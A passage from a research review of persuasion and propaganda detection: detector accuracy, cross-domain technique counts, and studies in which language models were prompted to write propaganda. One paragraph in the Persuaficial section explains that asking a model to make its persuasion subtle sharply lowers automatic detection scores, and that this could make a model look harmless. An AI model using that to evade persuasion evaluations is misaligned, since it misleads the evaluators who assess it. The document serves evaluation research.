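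Sawiński and colleagues also had the model rewrite the definitions based on its own mistakes. The average definition grew from 564 characters to 1,733, mostly because the model added cases where the technique applied. The new definitions raised F1, but for most techniques they lowered precision further.

The Slavic corpus contains 7,412 labels in 222 documents from the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments and Russian-language channels on the messaging platform Telegram. Piskorski and colleagues prompted five language models to identify which of the six families of techniques appeared in each sentence, an easier task than naming the technique. Micro-F1 still ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. The models did best on attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, with F1 scores of up to 0.56 and 0.50. No model exceeded 0.28 on distraction in any language.

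*Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as annotators on 200 sentences from the English news corpus and 200 from journalists' posts on X. Human annotators had labeled half of each set as containing propaganda. The models named any techniques they found in each sentence, and a sentence counted as propaganda if a model named at least one. On the news sentences, every model flagged at least 90% of those that humans had labeled as propaganda, but also flagged between 39% and 56% of the rest.

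Loaded language was the most common technique in these false alarms. One model applied this label to a notice offering free updates from the website Freedom Outpost, on the grounds that "freedom" has positive connotations. But some apparent errors are arguable. A model marked "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt, and Sharma and colleagues considered this a reasonable reading, though the human annotators had left the sentence unlabelled. The annotators of the 2019 corpus often missed instances they later accepted after discussion, so a detector's measured precision may be somewhat too low.

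Sharma and colleagues then put models in two groups of three, showed each model the others' labels and reasons, and had it label again. In each group the weakest model improved, the other two got worse, and none beat the best model working alone. The best result, an F1 of 0.84 on the posts from X, came from giving GPT-4o the labels of two human annotators and asking it to make the final decision. However, those annotators had also contributed to the reference labels, so GPT-4o was given much of the answer.

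All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Human disagreement will still limit how well a detector can score against any one set of labels, since even a detector that made no mistakes would get a mediocre score if the labels omitted half of what it found.

### Techniques that detectors find and miss

The table gives F1 scores from three sources. The SemEval-2020 column shows scores for the winner of the naming task, in which systems were given the spans. The GPT-4 column shows the best result for each technique across all the prompts Jose and Greenstadt tried. The last two columns show scores for classifiers that Piskorski and colleagues trained on Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and tested on whole sentences. Because the tasks differ, the scores are best compared within a column.

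| Technique | SemEval-2020 winner | GPT-4 | Bulgarian | Polish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Name-calling | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Doubt | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Whataboutism | 0.25 (merged with straw man and red herring) | not tested | 0.17 | 0.00 |
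| Causal oversimplification | 0.23 | not tested | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Loaded language and name-calling score well in most columns. They are frequent, usually short, and often recognisable from a single word. The techniques near the bottom depend on context and are mostly the ones human annotators found hard. The SemEval-2020 winner's lowest score was 0.08, on the merged label for bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum. The Slavic classifiers scored zero on guilt by association, false equivalence and slogans in all three languages.

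Difficulty only partly explains the scores. The Polish classifier scored 0.61 on appeal to values and the Bulgarian one scored zero, but the Polish training data had 176 sentences with that technique and the Bulgarian data had 41. The zeros are also uncertain because some techniques appear in fewer than ten test sentences.

These errors distort both the number of techniques counted in a model's writing and the apparent mix of techniques. News writers already use loaded language far more than straw men, and detectors exaggerate the difference because they find loaded language much more easily. A model that persuaded mainly by misrepresenting opposing arguments could therefore seem to use hardly any techniques.

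### Persuaficial and subtle persuasion

Most of these tests used text written by people. Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 texts in six languages, shows how detection changes when language models write the persuasive text. To build it, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*) started from human writing that annotators had already classed as persuasive. The English originals were news articles from SemEval-2023, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. The originals in the other five languages were news articles.

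Four language models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each produced four new versions of every text:

- a paraphrase that kept the level of persuasion the same
- a subtle version, with persuasion that was meant to be harder to detect
- an intensified version, with stronger persuasion
- an open-ended version, which the model wrote freely from a one-sentence factual summary of the original

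Two trained annotators checked a sample of 400 English texts. They both accepted 88% as faithful to the facts, persuasive and in line with the instructions. Most of the rejected texts had small factual changes. On the persuasion criteria alone, both annotators accepted 98%.

The same four models then acted as detectors. They received no examples and classified each text as persuasive or not, without naming techniques. Half of each test set was persuasive, and the other half was human-written text that annotators had labeled not persuasive. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over the four detectors.

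| Source of the English texts | Human original | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Diplomats' posts | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Reddit arguments | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Compared with the human originals, F1 was 0.7% lower on average for paraphrases and 20.4% lower for subtle versions. It was 5.3% higher for intensified versions and 9.8% higher for open-ended ones. The other five languages showed the same pattern, and F1 on open-ended text often exceeded 0.9.

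Some detectors did much worse on the subtle versions than the averages suggest. On the news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 on the originals to 0.40 on the subtle versions. The non-persuasive half of the test did not change, so the drop must come from persuasive texts that it no longer detected. Its scores imply that it detected roughly 60% to 70% of the human originals but only about a quarter to a third of the subtle rewrites.

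The Reddit results are weaker than they look. Half of the set is persuasive, so a detector that labeled every argument persuasive would have an F1 of 0.67, and none of the four detectors clearly beat that on the human arguments. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.67 and lost only 6% on the subtle versions, but a detector that labeled almost everything persuasive would also show a small loss.

People wrote all the non-persuasive texts, so a detector could have picked out the open-ended texts by their machine-like style. This is probably not the main explanation, because language models also wrote the paraphrases, which were no easier to detect than the originals. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest instead that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when they write freely.

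Their comparison of 196 linguistic features in 1,500 pairs of English texts supports this. The intensified versions used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "worst". The subtle ones used "might" more often and had more plain declarative sentences. Model-written text of every kind tended to have a more varied vocabulary and repeat words less than the human originals. Less repetition of words could lower the count for the repetition technique even if the model argued in much the same way.

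Modzelewski and colleagues had annotators judge whether the text was persuasive, but did not measure readers' opinions before and after reading it. The study therefore doesn't establish whether subtle persuasion works as well as the more detectable kind, and some of the subtle versions may have been less persuasive. The result shows that a single instruction, to make the persuasion harder to detect, can sharply reduce a score based on automatic detection. Someone who wanted a model to look harmless could easily add that instruction.

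### When a weak detector can still rank texts

A detector can be wrong about many sentences and still put groups of texts in the right order. Suppose it correctly flags a share *r* of the sentences that contain a technique and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. If the true share of sentences with a technique is *p*, then:

share flagged = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*

The flagged share rises with the true share as long as *r* is larger than *f*. If *r* and *f* are also the same for every group, the group with more techniques will get the higher score, given enough sentences for chance errors to even out.

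Sharma and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4o flagged 94% of news sentences with propaganda and 45% of those without it. At those rates, if one newspaper used propaganda techniques in 20% of its sentences and another in 40%, GPT-4o would flag about 55% of the first newspaper's sentences and 65% of the second's. Both figures are far too high, and the gap between them is half the true gap, but they rank the newspapers correctly.

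On the posts from X, GPT-4o flagged only 73% of the sentences that contained propaganda and 20% of those that did not. If 40% of the sentences in a set of posts contained a technique, it would therefore flag about 41% of them overall. That is lower than its score for the newspaper with half as many techniques. News articles with no techniques would score 45%, the same as posts with techniques in 47% of their sentences. Adding more text would not help, because these errors are systematic and would not average out.

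In the equation for measurement invariance, *f* is the baseline and *r* − *f* is the slope. GPT-4o's slopes are similar in the two domains, at 0.49 and 0.53, but its baselines are 0.45 and 0.20. Each baseline comes from 100 sentences and could be off by several percentage points, but hardly by enough to close the 25-point gap. For a version of DeepSeek R1, the slope differs between domains instead of the baseline. It wrongly flagged 44% of the sentences without propaganda in both domains, but it caught 95% of the propaganda in news and only 81% on X.

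Error rates are likely to differ between domains. The GPT models often mistook posts on X for slogans, probably because short, punchy phrases and capital letters are normal there. Different annotators also labeled the X posts and the news corpus, so part of the difference in error rates may come from how they applied the labels. Moving from politics to medicine or finance would change the vocabulary as well as the format, and could easily produce larger differences.

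Even within one domain, a classifier may make different errors on different models' texts if the models write in different styles. Persuaficial's detectors caught far fewer subtly persuasive texts than overtly persuasive ones on the same topics. If one language model wrote about an election in measured prose and another in slogans, the second could score higher because its persuasion was easier to spot. To check for this and correct for some of it, an evaluator needs human labels for a sample from every model and domain in the comparison.

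## How does technique use differ between domains?

Even a detector with the same error rates in every domain would score domains differently if their writers used different techniques. For example, medical leaflets routinely cite authorities and campaign speeches attack opponents. Researchers have measured such differences in disinformation, parliamentary debates, fact-checks and political advertising, but few have tried to separate the effect of a text's subject from that of its format.

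### Four kinds of disinformation, one classifier

*A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) compared disinformation about Islamic issues, COVID-19, climate change and the Russo-Ukrainian war. The study ran one classifier on texts from four existing datasets and examined 16 techniques. The classifier comes from the University of Sheffield and is available through its online service, GATE Cloud.

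They expressed the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a technique are the share of cases that have it, divided by the share that don't. An odds ratio compares the odds in one domain with the odds elsewhere:

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the technique's share in the domain and *q* is its share elsewhere. A technique with a 20% share in climate texts and a 2% share elsewhere has odds of 0.25 and about 0.02, so its odds ratio is about 12. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the technique is less common in that domain.

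Four of the highest ratios were:

| Technique | Domain | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | Russo-Ukrainian war | 19.28 |
| Appeal to values | Russo-Ukrainian war | 13.26 |
| Appeal to authority | Climate change | 11.37 |
| Repetition | Islamic issues | 10.15 |

These are large differences, but an odds ratio doesn't measure how common a technique is. A ratio of 11.37 would fit a technique with a 50% share in one domain and 8% elsewhere, or one with a 1% share and 0.09% elsewhere. The second technique would hardly affect a total score.

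Doubt and loaded language appeared in all four domains, but the odds ratio for loaded language ranged from 0.39 in one domain to 2.07 in another. If its share elsewhere were 30% in both cases, those ratios would correspond to shares of about 14% and 47%.

The wording of a technique also changed with the subject. Leite and colleagues analysed this with LIWC, a program that counts words in linguistic and psychological categories, and made a detailed case study of climate disinformation. They concluded that linguistic, psychological and cultural factors shape how writers adapt a technique to a theme. A classifier that learned appeal to authority from articles quoting politicians and bishops may therefore be worse at recognising it when the authority is a glaciologist.

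### What else could produce the ratios

The climate dataset has only 254 sentences, so chance could have shifted its ratios considerably. If 25 of those sentences contained an appeal to authority, a 95% interval around the ratio of 11.37 would run from about 7.5 to 17, allowing for chance in the climate sample alone. If only five did, it would run from about 4.7 to 28. Both intervals are well above 1, so the small sample makes the size of the difference uncertain but probably not its direction.

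Format is a more serious problem. The four datasets mix tweets, short claims and full articles, and the climate texts are single sentences. A single sentence leaves almost no room to repeat a phrase, so some of the difference in repetition could come from text length rather than subject.

The domains also differ in who wrote the texts. The war texts come from EUvsDisinfo, a collection of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Pro-Kremlin outlets may habitually accuse Western governments of double standards, whatever the subject, in which case the 19.28 for appeal to hypocrisy reflects those outlets more than writing about war. A Ukrainian newspaper covering the same battles might rarely use the technique. Many of the war texts were also machine translations, and translation software can soften an insult or make a neutral phrase sound loaded.

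The classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.24 in its developers' tests, and it may raise more false alarms in one domain than in another, as GPT-4o did on news and posts from X. If a technique occurred in 5% of sentences in two domains and the classifier caught half of those sentences in both, false-alarm rates of 1% and 15% would be enough to produce an odds ratio of 5.6. Climate claims, for example, often mention scientists, and a classifier could easily mistake some of those mentions for appeals to authority.

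A significance test can't rule out any of these explanations, because it only addresses chance. The ratio of 13.26 for appeal to values is best treated as tentative, because Leite and colleagues don't discuss it, although they do discuss the results for authority, hypocrisy and repetition.

Leite and colleagues published the study at a web conference in 2025. The published abstract repeats the general finding without any ratios, so the figures above come from the 2024 preprint. The code repository lists a COVID-19 dataset called CoAID, but the preprint cites a different one, which makes the figures harder to reproduce.

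One classifier gave very different mixes of techniques for four collections of disinformation. Some of the difference probably reflects how people write about those subjects, since studies with human labels also find that some techniques cluster around particular topics. But the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the topic, and it would be a mistake to use 11.37 or 19.28 as a correction factor for other texts.

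### Human labels from two parliaments and Telegram

Piskorski and colleagues had people label the parliamentary debates and Telegram posts in the Slavic corpus, so comparing the two domains doesn't require a classifier. The percentages below come from their label counts and show each technique's share of all the labels in the relevant part of the corpus.

| Technique | Bulgarian parliament | Polish parliament | Russian Telegram |
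| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | 11.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Doubt | 12.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Name-calling | 11.2% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Appeal to values | 1.8% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Repetition | 4.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Causal oversimplification | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.0% |

Technique use can differ even within a genre. In parliamentary debates, the odds of a label being an appeal to values are 4.7 times as high in the Polish documents as in the Bulgarian ones. Topic is a likely reason. Abortion was a subject of 14 of the 53 Polish documents and none of the Bulgarian ones, while the war in Ukraine was a subject of 42 of the 79 Bulgarian documents and five of the Polish ones. Piskorski and colleagues found that appeals to values were more frequent in documents about abortion and demographics, and that appeals to fear stood out in documents about hate speech. However, each language had its own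 team of annotators, who may have applied the labels differently, and politicians in the two countries may have different habits.

Comparing the Bulgarian debates with the Telegram posts comes closer to holding the topic constant, since more than half of the documents in each concern the war, but the two still differ in genre and in their mix of techniques. The odds of a label being repetition are about 11 times as high in the Bulgarian debates, slightly more than the ratio Leite and colleagues reported for repetition in texts about Islamic issues. Politicians repeat phrases for rhythm in speeches, which people rarely do in short posts. This ratio is unstable because annotators marked repetition only four times in the Telegram posts, and four more labels would have halved it. The odds of a label being causal oversimplification are about four times as high in the Telegram posts, and that difference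 is based on more labels, 120 there and 95 in the Bulgarian debates.

In this corpus, the ranking of domains by overall technique use depends on the measure. Based on approximate word counts, the Polish debates have about 47 labels per thousand words, the Bulgarian debates 36 and Telegram 34. The order reverses for the share of sentences containing at least one technique, which is 58.7% on Telegram, 50.0% in the Bulgarian debates and 46.3% in the Polish debates.

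Both sets of figures are correct. In the Polish debates, annotators often put several labels in one sentence, giving 3,048 labels in 2,092 sentences. On Telegram, a single label could extend over more than one sentence, so 1,089 labels covered 1,218 sentences. An evaluator could therefore find a language model's parliamentary speeches less rhetorical than its Telegram posts with one denominator and more rhetorical with another.

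### Topic and channel in fact-checked claims

Comparing texts of the same kind reduces the problem of format. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o coded the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers consolidated the resulting 28,000 codes into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Of the 23 techniques in SemEval's propaganda taxonomy, 20 have at least a partial counterpart among these strategies.

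Appeals to authority appeared in 54% to 70% of claims, depending on the topic. Emotional appeals varied much more, from 39% to 84%. Other strategies were concentrated in particular topics. For example, scarcity, which presents something as rare or available only briefly, appeared in 19.5% of claims about science and technology but in no more than 8% on any other topic.

Appeals to fear had the clearest link with health. Health and medicine accounted for 17.3% of all claims but 35.2% of those that appealed to fear. Since 30% of all claims appealed to fear, this implies that about 61% of health claims did so, compared with about 24% of the rest, an odds ratio of roughly 5. Much of the data comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, so health claims from outside the pandemic might appeal to fear less often.

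Guo and colleagues also used a regression to predict whether a claim came from social media, based on the 13 groups of strategies and holding topic, language and month constant. Overall, 30.2% of the claims came from social media. Claims with an emotional appeal were 3.0 percentage points more likely to come from social media, and claims with vivid imagery were 3.1 points more likely. Claims that manipulated information, for example by quoting a statistic misleadingly, were 0.7 points less likely.

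The differences between channels were larger after controlling for topic, language and month than in the raw data, so topic alone does not explain them. The effect of channel is small, however, as the strategies explained only 0.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those three factors. Channel might have mattered more if the texts had been complete posts and articles instead of fact-checked claims, which are usually short statements wherever they first appeared.

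These figures warrant caution for two reasons. A language model did the initial coding, and it may have labeled a claim as using fear partly because the claim was about a disease. Each claim could also have at most five labels, so a topic with many fear labels had less room for other strategies. Guo and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not conclude that the people spreading the claims deliberately adapted their rhetoric to each topic.

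### Conventions that look like persuasiveness

If an evaluator used appeals to fear as part of a persuasiveness score, a language model that imitated ordinary claims perfectly would score 61% on health and 24% on other topics. This difference would only reflect how often people appeal to fear on each topic. The evaluator might conclude that the model was dangerously persuasive about health, even though its health claims might be no better at changing minds than its claims about other topics. The mix of techniques that language models use does vary by topic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that logical appeals dominate their replies about marketing and politics, while the mix in mental-health conversations is different.

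Genre can produce the same mistake within a single topic. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) finds that the proportion of straight reporting is more than six times as high in its mainstream news collection as in its propagandist one. Suppose opinion articles average 30 technique labels each and reports average five, whichever outlet publishes them. An outlet with 70% opinion articles would then average 22.5 labels per article, and one with 10% would average 7.5. The first outlet would seem three times as propagandistic, although both outlets used techniques at the same rate within each genre. A language model asked for an op-ed in one domain and an explainer in another would show the same kind of difference.

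Whether one group uses a technique more than another can depend on which texts are compared. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) studied texts that correct misinformation. They began with about two million Community Notes, which are corrections written by users of X. They compared these with professional fact-checks from both the Database of Known Fakes, a large collection from fact-checking organisations around the world, and EUvsDisinfo, which supplied 8,522 English-language rebuttals of pro-Kremlin disinformation. They applied the same Sheffield classifier to all three sets and counted a technique only if the classifier was at least 80% confident.

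Community Notes did not contain more techniques on average than the professional texts from the Database of Known Fakes or EUvsDisinfo. The results for individual techniques depended heavily on which source Community Notes were compared with. Four of the 23 techniques were significantly more common in Community Notes than in the database, but twelve were more common than in EUvsDisinfo. Attacks on someone's reputation were less common in Community Notes than in the database and more common than in EUvsDisinfo. Repetition was more common in Community Notes than in the database and less common than in EUvsDisinfo.

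Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva attribute these differences partly to editorial rules and subject matter, since EUvsDisinfo has a narrow geopolitical focus and a stricter format. Text length may also contribute, because they recorded whether each technique appeared anywhere in a text, up to a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and a longer text has more chances to contain one. A fact-checker may also quote an insult when correcting the claim that contains it, and a classifier that reads only the words could count the insult as the fact-checker's own technique.

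### A news detector on political advertisements

Political advertising offers a test of whether a detector developed for one domain works in another. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, collected 56,958 Facebook advertisements from the 2022 Australian federal election. A political scientist labelled 658 sentences from them, and the team classed the 368 that contained at least one technique as persuasive and the other 290 as neutral.

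The detector had been one of the strongest on SemEval's English news articles. When the team trained it on the SemEval data and tested it on 165 sentences from the advertisements, its accuracy was 59%. Labeling every sentence persuasive would have been almost as accurate, since 56% of them were.

Meguellati and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on 493 sentences from the advertisements instead, and its accuracy on the test sentences rose to 82%. The other four types of model also improved, from 55–58% to 76–80%. Even the simplest of them was now far more accurate than the best model trained on news. An evaluator entering a new domain seems likely to gain more from labelling a modest number of examples from that domain than from finding a more sophisticated detector.

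Not all of the improvement comes from the change of domain. The political scientist had looked for only the five most common techniques, which make up about 70% of the SemEval labels, while a SemEval sentence counted as persuasive if it contained any of 23. Some of the news-trained detector's errors therefore came from this difference in definition. Translation may also have contributed, because the team trained the detector on French articles translated into English. A bilingual annotator checked 100 translated sentences and found a change of meaning in only two, but a translation can change a sentence's tone without changing its meaning.

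Even after retraining, the detector's errors reflected the conventions of advertising. It tended to flag neutral sentences that were polite or about the future, and it missed persuasion in questions and in long sentences with several clauses. Politicians asking for votes naturally talk about the future, so their ordinary way of speaking can raise the score.

The team used the retrained detector to score each remaining advertisement by the share of its sentences classed as persuasive. Of these advertisements, 46.4% scored above 80% and 12.6% scored 20% or lower. One low-scoring advertisement described a cut in the small-business tax rate and a new bonus deduction for training staff. A political party paid for it in the hope of winning votes, just as other campaigns paid for the emotive ones. The score distinguishes two styles of campaigning but doesn't measure which was better at winning votes.

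Spending shifted toward high-scoring advertisements during the campaign. Daily spending on them peaked shortly before the election at 4.8 times its level on the day the election was called, compared with 2.2 times for low-scoring ones. A benchmark built from the last week of a campaign could therefore differ from one built a month earlier, even if both covered the same parties on the same platform.

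### Would a shared core of techniques help?

One possible remedy is to count only the techniques that occur in every domain. These would be doubt and loaded language in the study by Leite and colleagues, and appeals to authority and emotion in the one by Guo and colleagues. Limiting the score to these would at least avoid treating a technique characteristic of one domain, such as appeals to hypocrisy in pro-Kremlin texts, as a general sign of persuasiveness.

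Some evidence suggests that domains have more in common than their different technique counts imply. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, found that giving a language model information about the parts of each argument and their types significantly improved its detection of persuasion across very different domains. They explain that persuasive arguments in any domain tend to rely on sound reasoning and evidence, the credibility of the source, or the audience's emotions and beliefs.

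A detector's scores may not be comparable across domains even if its features help it recognise persuasion in all of them, because a technique can appear in every domain and still have a different baseline in each. Loaded language is the clearest case, with odds ratios from 0.39 to 2.07 across the four kinds of disinformation. Emotional appeals would be no better for comparing domains, since they appeared in 39% to 84% of claims, depending on the topic. Averaging several shared techniques would help only if their differences between domains cancelled out.

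Guo and colleagues found that conspiracy theories appeared with appeals to fear, and with fabricated information, more often than chance would predict in all 15 languages with enough claims to test. These pairings held even though conspiracy theories appeared in 20.0% of Slovenian claims and only 1.2% of Hindi ones. Some other combinations varied by domain. Appeals to group identity appeared with conspiracy theories less often than expected in the data as a whole, but more often than expected in claims about health, the environment and religion.

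Psychometricians face a similar problem when they compare scores from two versions of an exam. They often include some of the same questions in both, called anchor items, and use them to put the scores on one scale. But a question can serve as an anchor only if equally able candidates in both groups are equally likely to answer it correctly. Similarly, a technique could serve as an anchor only if equally persuasive texts from different domains contained it equally often, and testing that would take data on how readers responded. Two of these studies included such data. Guo and colleagues had people rate how believable claims were, and Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva analysed ratings of how helpful Community Notes were. But neither study tested this condition for techniques.

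A core set of techniques would also leave out much of what distinguishes domains. If climate disinformation relies on appeals to authority, a score that excludes them would miss an important part of it. Including them would raise the scores of all climate texts, even honest ones that cite a genuine expert.

Comparing two language models on the same topic and in the same format avoids most of the difficulties of comparing across domains, because the same conventions apply to both models. An evaluator could report that one model's health leaflets contain more appeals to fear than the other's, or more than leaflets written by people. Ranking a model's leaflets against its election speeches would require knowing how much of each count comes from the conventions of the format.

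## What do the labels show in text written by language models?

Researchers who count techniques in model-written text usually give several models the same topics and ask for the same kind of article, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing domains. But the labels still partly reflect the prompt, because a model will use more loaded language when asked for urgency than when asked for neutrality.

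### Three models told to write propaganda

Jose and colleagues started with 1,000 news articles, 553 of which their own classifier had identified as propaganda. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to reduce each article to a short thesis. The theses covered varied subjects, including Saudi oil exports, the Irish border after Brexit and Filipino workers in Bahrain, but the paper doesn't report results by subject.

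OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 (the 8-billion-parameter version) and Mistral Small 3 wrote articles from these theses. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. One prompt asked for propaganda and told the model to turn the thesis into an extreme position, use only supporting facts, adopt a "passionate and urgent tone" and try to manipulate the reader. A second prompt asked for a neutral news article without emotionally charged or loaded language.

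The first prompt practically asks for loaded language and the second forbids it, so a large gap in technique use between the two sets of articles shows first of all that the models followed instructions. But GPT-4, o1 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic refused the propaganda prompt, so the study has no technique counts for them. An evaluator who scored a refusal as zero techniques would rank these models as the least persuasive, although they might have written very persuasive articles if the request had been worded differently.

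Jose and colleagues used two detectors on the results. The first classifies a whole article as propaganda or not, and had an F1 of 0.98 on its test articles. The second uses six separate classifiers, trained on the 2019 corpus, to check each sentence for loaded language, name-calling, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. An early version that had to find the exact phrase had an F1 of 0.30. Detecting only whether a sentence contained the technique raised the average to 0.82, with scores from 0.76 for doubt to 0.92 for flag-waving.

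The 0.82 is hard to compare with the much lower scores of other detectors because the task is easier and the figure probably averages over sentences with and without the technique. For name-calling, the paper reports a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.84, but an F1 for one class always lies between its precision and its recall. If the scores do cover both classes, correctly identifying sentences without the technique also raises the detector's score.

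A detector's measured precision also depends on how common the technique is in the test data. Jose and colleagues balanced their data by discarding some of the ordinary sentences, and don't say whether the test set kept its natural proportions. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the sentences with a technique and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Its precision would be 0.80 on a balanced test set, but 0.31 in an article where one sentence in ten contains the technique. The team tried to limit false positives by counting a label only when the classifier was at least 90% confident.

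### More emotive than human propaganda

The article-level detector classed 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda articles, 99% of Mistral's and 77% of Llama's as propaganda. It also classed 14.4% of Llama's supposedly neutral articles and 24.5% of Mistral's as propaganda, but none of GPT-4o's. The detector may have been right about some of these neutral articles, because a thesis taken from a slanted article can carry the slant into a rewrite meant to be neutral.

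Technique counts explain little about which neutral articles the detector flagged. Llama's flagged articles contained 2.6 techniques on average, and its other neutral articles contained 2.2. Mistral's averages were 2.6 and 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The article-level detector evidently responds to features that the six technique classifiers don't capture.

The table compares technique use in the models' propaganda and in human propaganda, as measured by the sentence-level detector. Its last two columns give kappa scores from a separate check, in which people labelled a sample of Llama's articles.

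| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 | Agreement between people | Agreement between detector and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | more | more | more | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | more | more | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | no clear difference | twice as much | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
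| Name-calling | no clear difference | about a third as much | about half as much | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Doubt | dropped | dropped | dropped | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral all used emotive wording, exaggeration and appeals to group pride more than human propagandists did. One model-written article praised glass bottles as a refuge from "the poisonous grasp of plastic". Llama and Mistral insulted people less often than human writers did. GPT-4o used all five remaining techniques more than the other two models did.

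The models were prompted to be extreme, passionate and one-sided, whereas the human writers wrote for their outlets without those instructions. Giving human writers the same instructions would make the comparison fairer. Without that, "more loaded language than humans" means only that the models used more of it than a particular collection of human propaganda did.

The counts are also totals per article, not adjusted for length, and the detector can assign a technique only once per sentence, so sentence length affects the score. If a writer put "heartless plan" and "shamefully ignored" in one sentence about the Mill Lane clinic, the detector would count loaded language once, but it would count it twice if the phrases were in separate sentences. Modzelewski and colleagues tested four models, and longer sentences were one of the clearest differences between the human originals and the paraphrases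 for only one of them, Llama 3.3 70B. A model that writes longer sentences would score lower than one that uses the same words in shorter sentences.

### Checking the labels on 200 articles

The detector may perform differently on model-written text than on the news corpus, so Jose and colleagues had three experts label 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's answers. One expert read all 200 and the other two read 100 each.

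The experts agreed closely on whether an article was propaganda (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), and the detector agreed closely with each of them (kappa between 0.86 and 0.97). The expert who read every article rejected 13 of the 85 that the detector had classed as propaganda, and found no propaganda that it had missed. But the experts differed on how often the detector was wrong. In the first hundred articles, this expert counted six false alarms and a colleague counted none.

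The experts marked techniques phrase by phrase, and the team compared the number of labels per technique in each article. The detector agreed well with the experts on loaded language (0.70 to 0.75), about as well as the experts agreed with one another. On appeal to fear, the experts agreed closely with one another (0.77 and 0.78), but the detector's agreement with them was only 0.45 to 0.52. People can therefore recognise appeals to fear in model-written text more consistently than this detector can, and the finding that GPT-4o used four times as many as human writers depends on a detector that is rather weak at identifying them.

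Even the good agreement scores are limited evidence, because they compare only how many times each technique was marked in an article. Two labellers who each marked three loaded phrases would agree perfectly even if none of the phrases were the same. The calculation also put all counts of four or more into one category. Llama's propaganda averaged 24.1 labels per article across five techniques, so at least one technique must have averaged more than four. When the correct count is four or more, a detector that reports twice that number gets the same agreement score as one that counts correctly.

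The sample also mixed propaganda with neutral articles, so a detector could agree with the experts fairly often just by giving many labels to propaganda and few to neutral text. An evaluator who wants to rank models' propaganda needs to know how well the detector counts techniques within the propaganda articles alone.

The experts labelled only Llama's articles, yet the study uses the detector to compare Llama with GPT-4o and Mistral. The detector may make different errors on those models' articles because of their styles. Labelling another hundred articles from each of the other models would have tested this.

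Agreement between the detector and the experts on doubt ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and the team dropped the label from the main analysis. The detector had mostly learned to flag questions, such as whether somebody had really deployed something, and needed more examples of doubt expressed as a statement. Dropping the label was reasonable, but doubt is one of the most common techniques labeled in human disinformation. A model that undermined trust in a vaccine by casting doubt on the people who tested it could score low on the five remaining techniques.

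### Earthquakes and sugar prices

Jose and colleagues also read sentences the detector had flagged. It marked a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language. It marked a message from someone "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, apparently because of the words "our state". A report that people were wondering when the next major earthquake would hit the west coast counted as an appeal to fear. The detector could also wrongly attribute quoted insults to the reporter.

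A detector trained on political news can easily make such mistakes in other domains, because market reporters routinely use words like "languishing" and an accurate report about earthquakes has to mention danger.

The paper gives examples of these errors but no error rate, so it doesn't show how often they occur. Even a few could change a comparison of neutral texts. GPT-4o's neutral articles contained an average of 1.2 labels, and Llama's and Mistral's contained 2.6. If the detector wrongly flagged one sentence in twenty in a 40-sentence market report, it would add two labels, enough to put GPT-4o's market reports above the average for the other two models. Two extra labels would hardly matter in a propaganda article with 24. The detector is therefore much better suited to distinguishing blatant propaganda from neutral news than to comparing how models write about medicine or finance when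 nobody has asked for propaganda.

### From 24.1 techniques to 1.8

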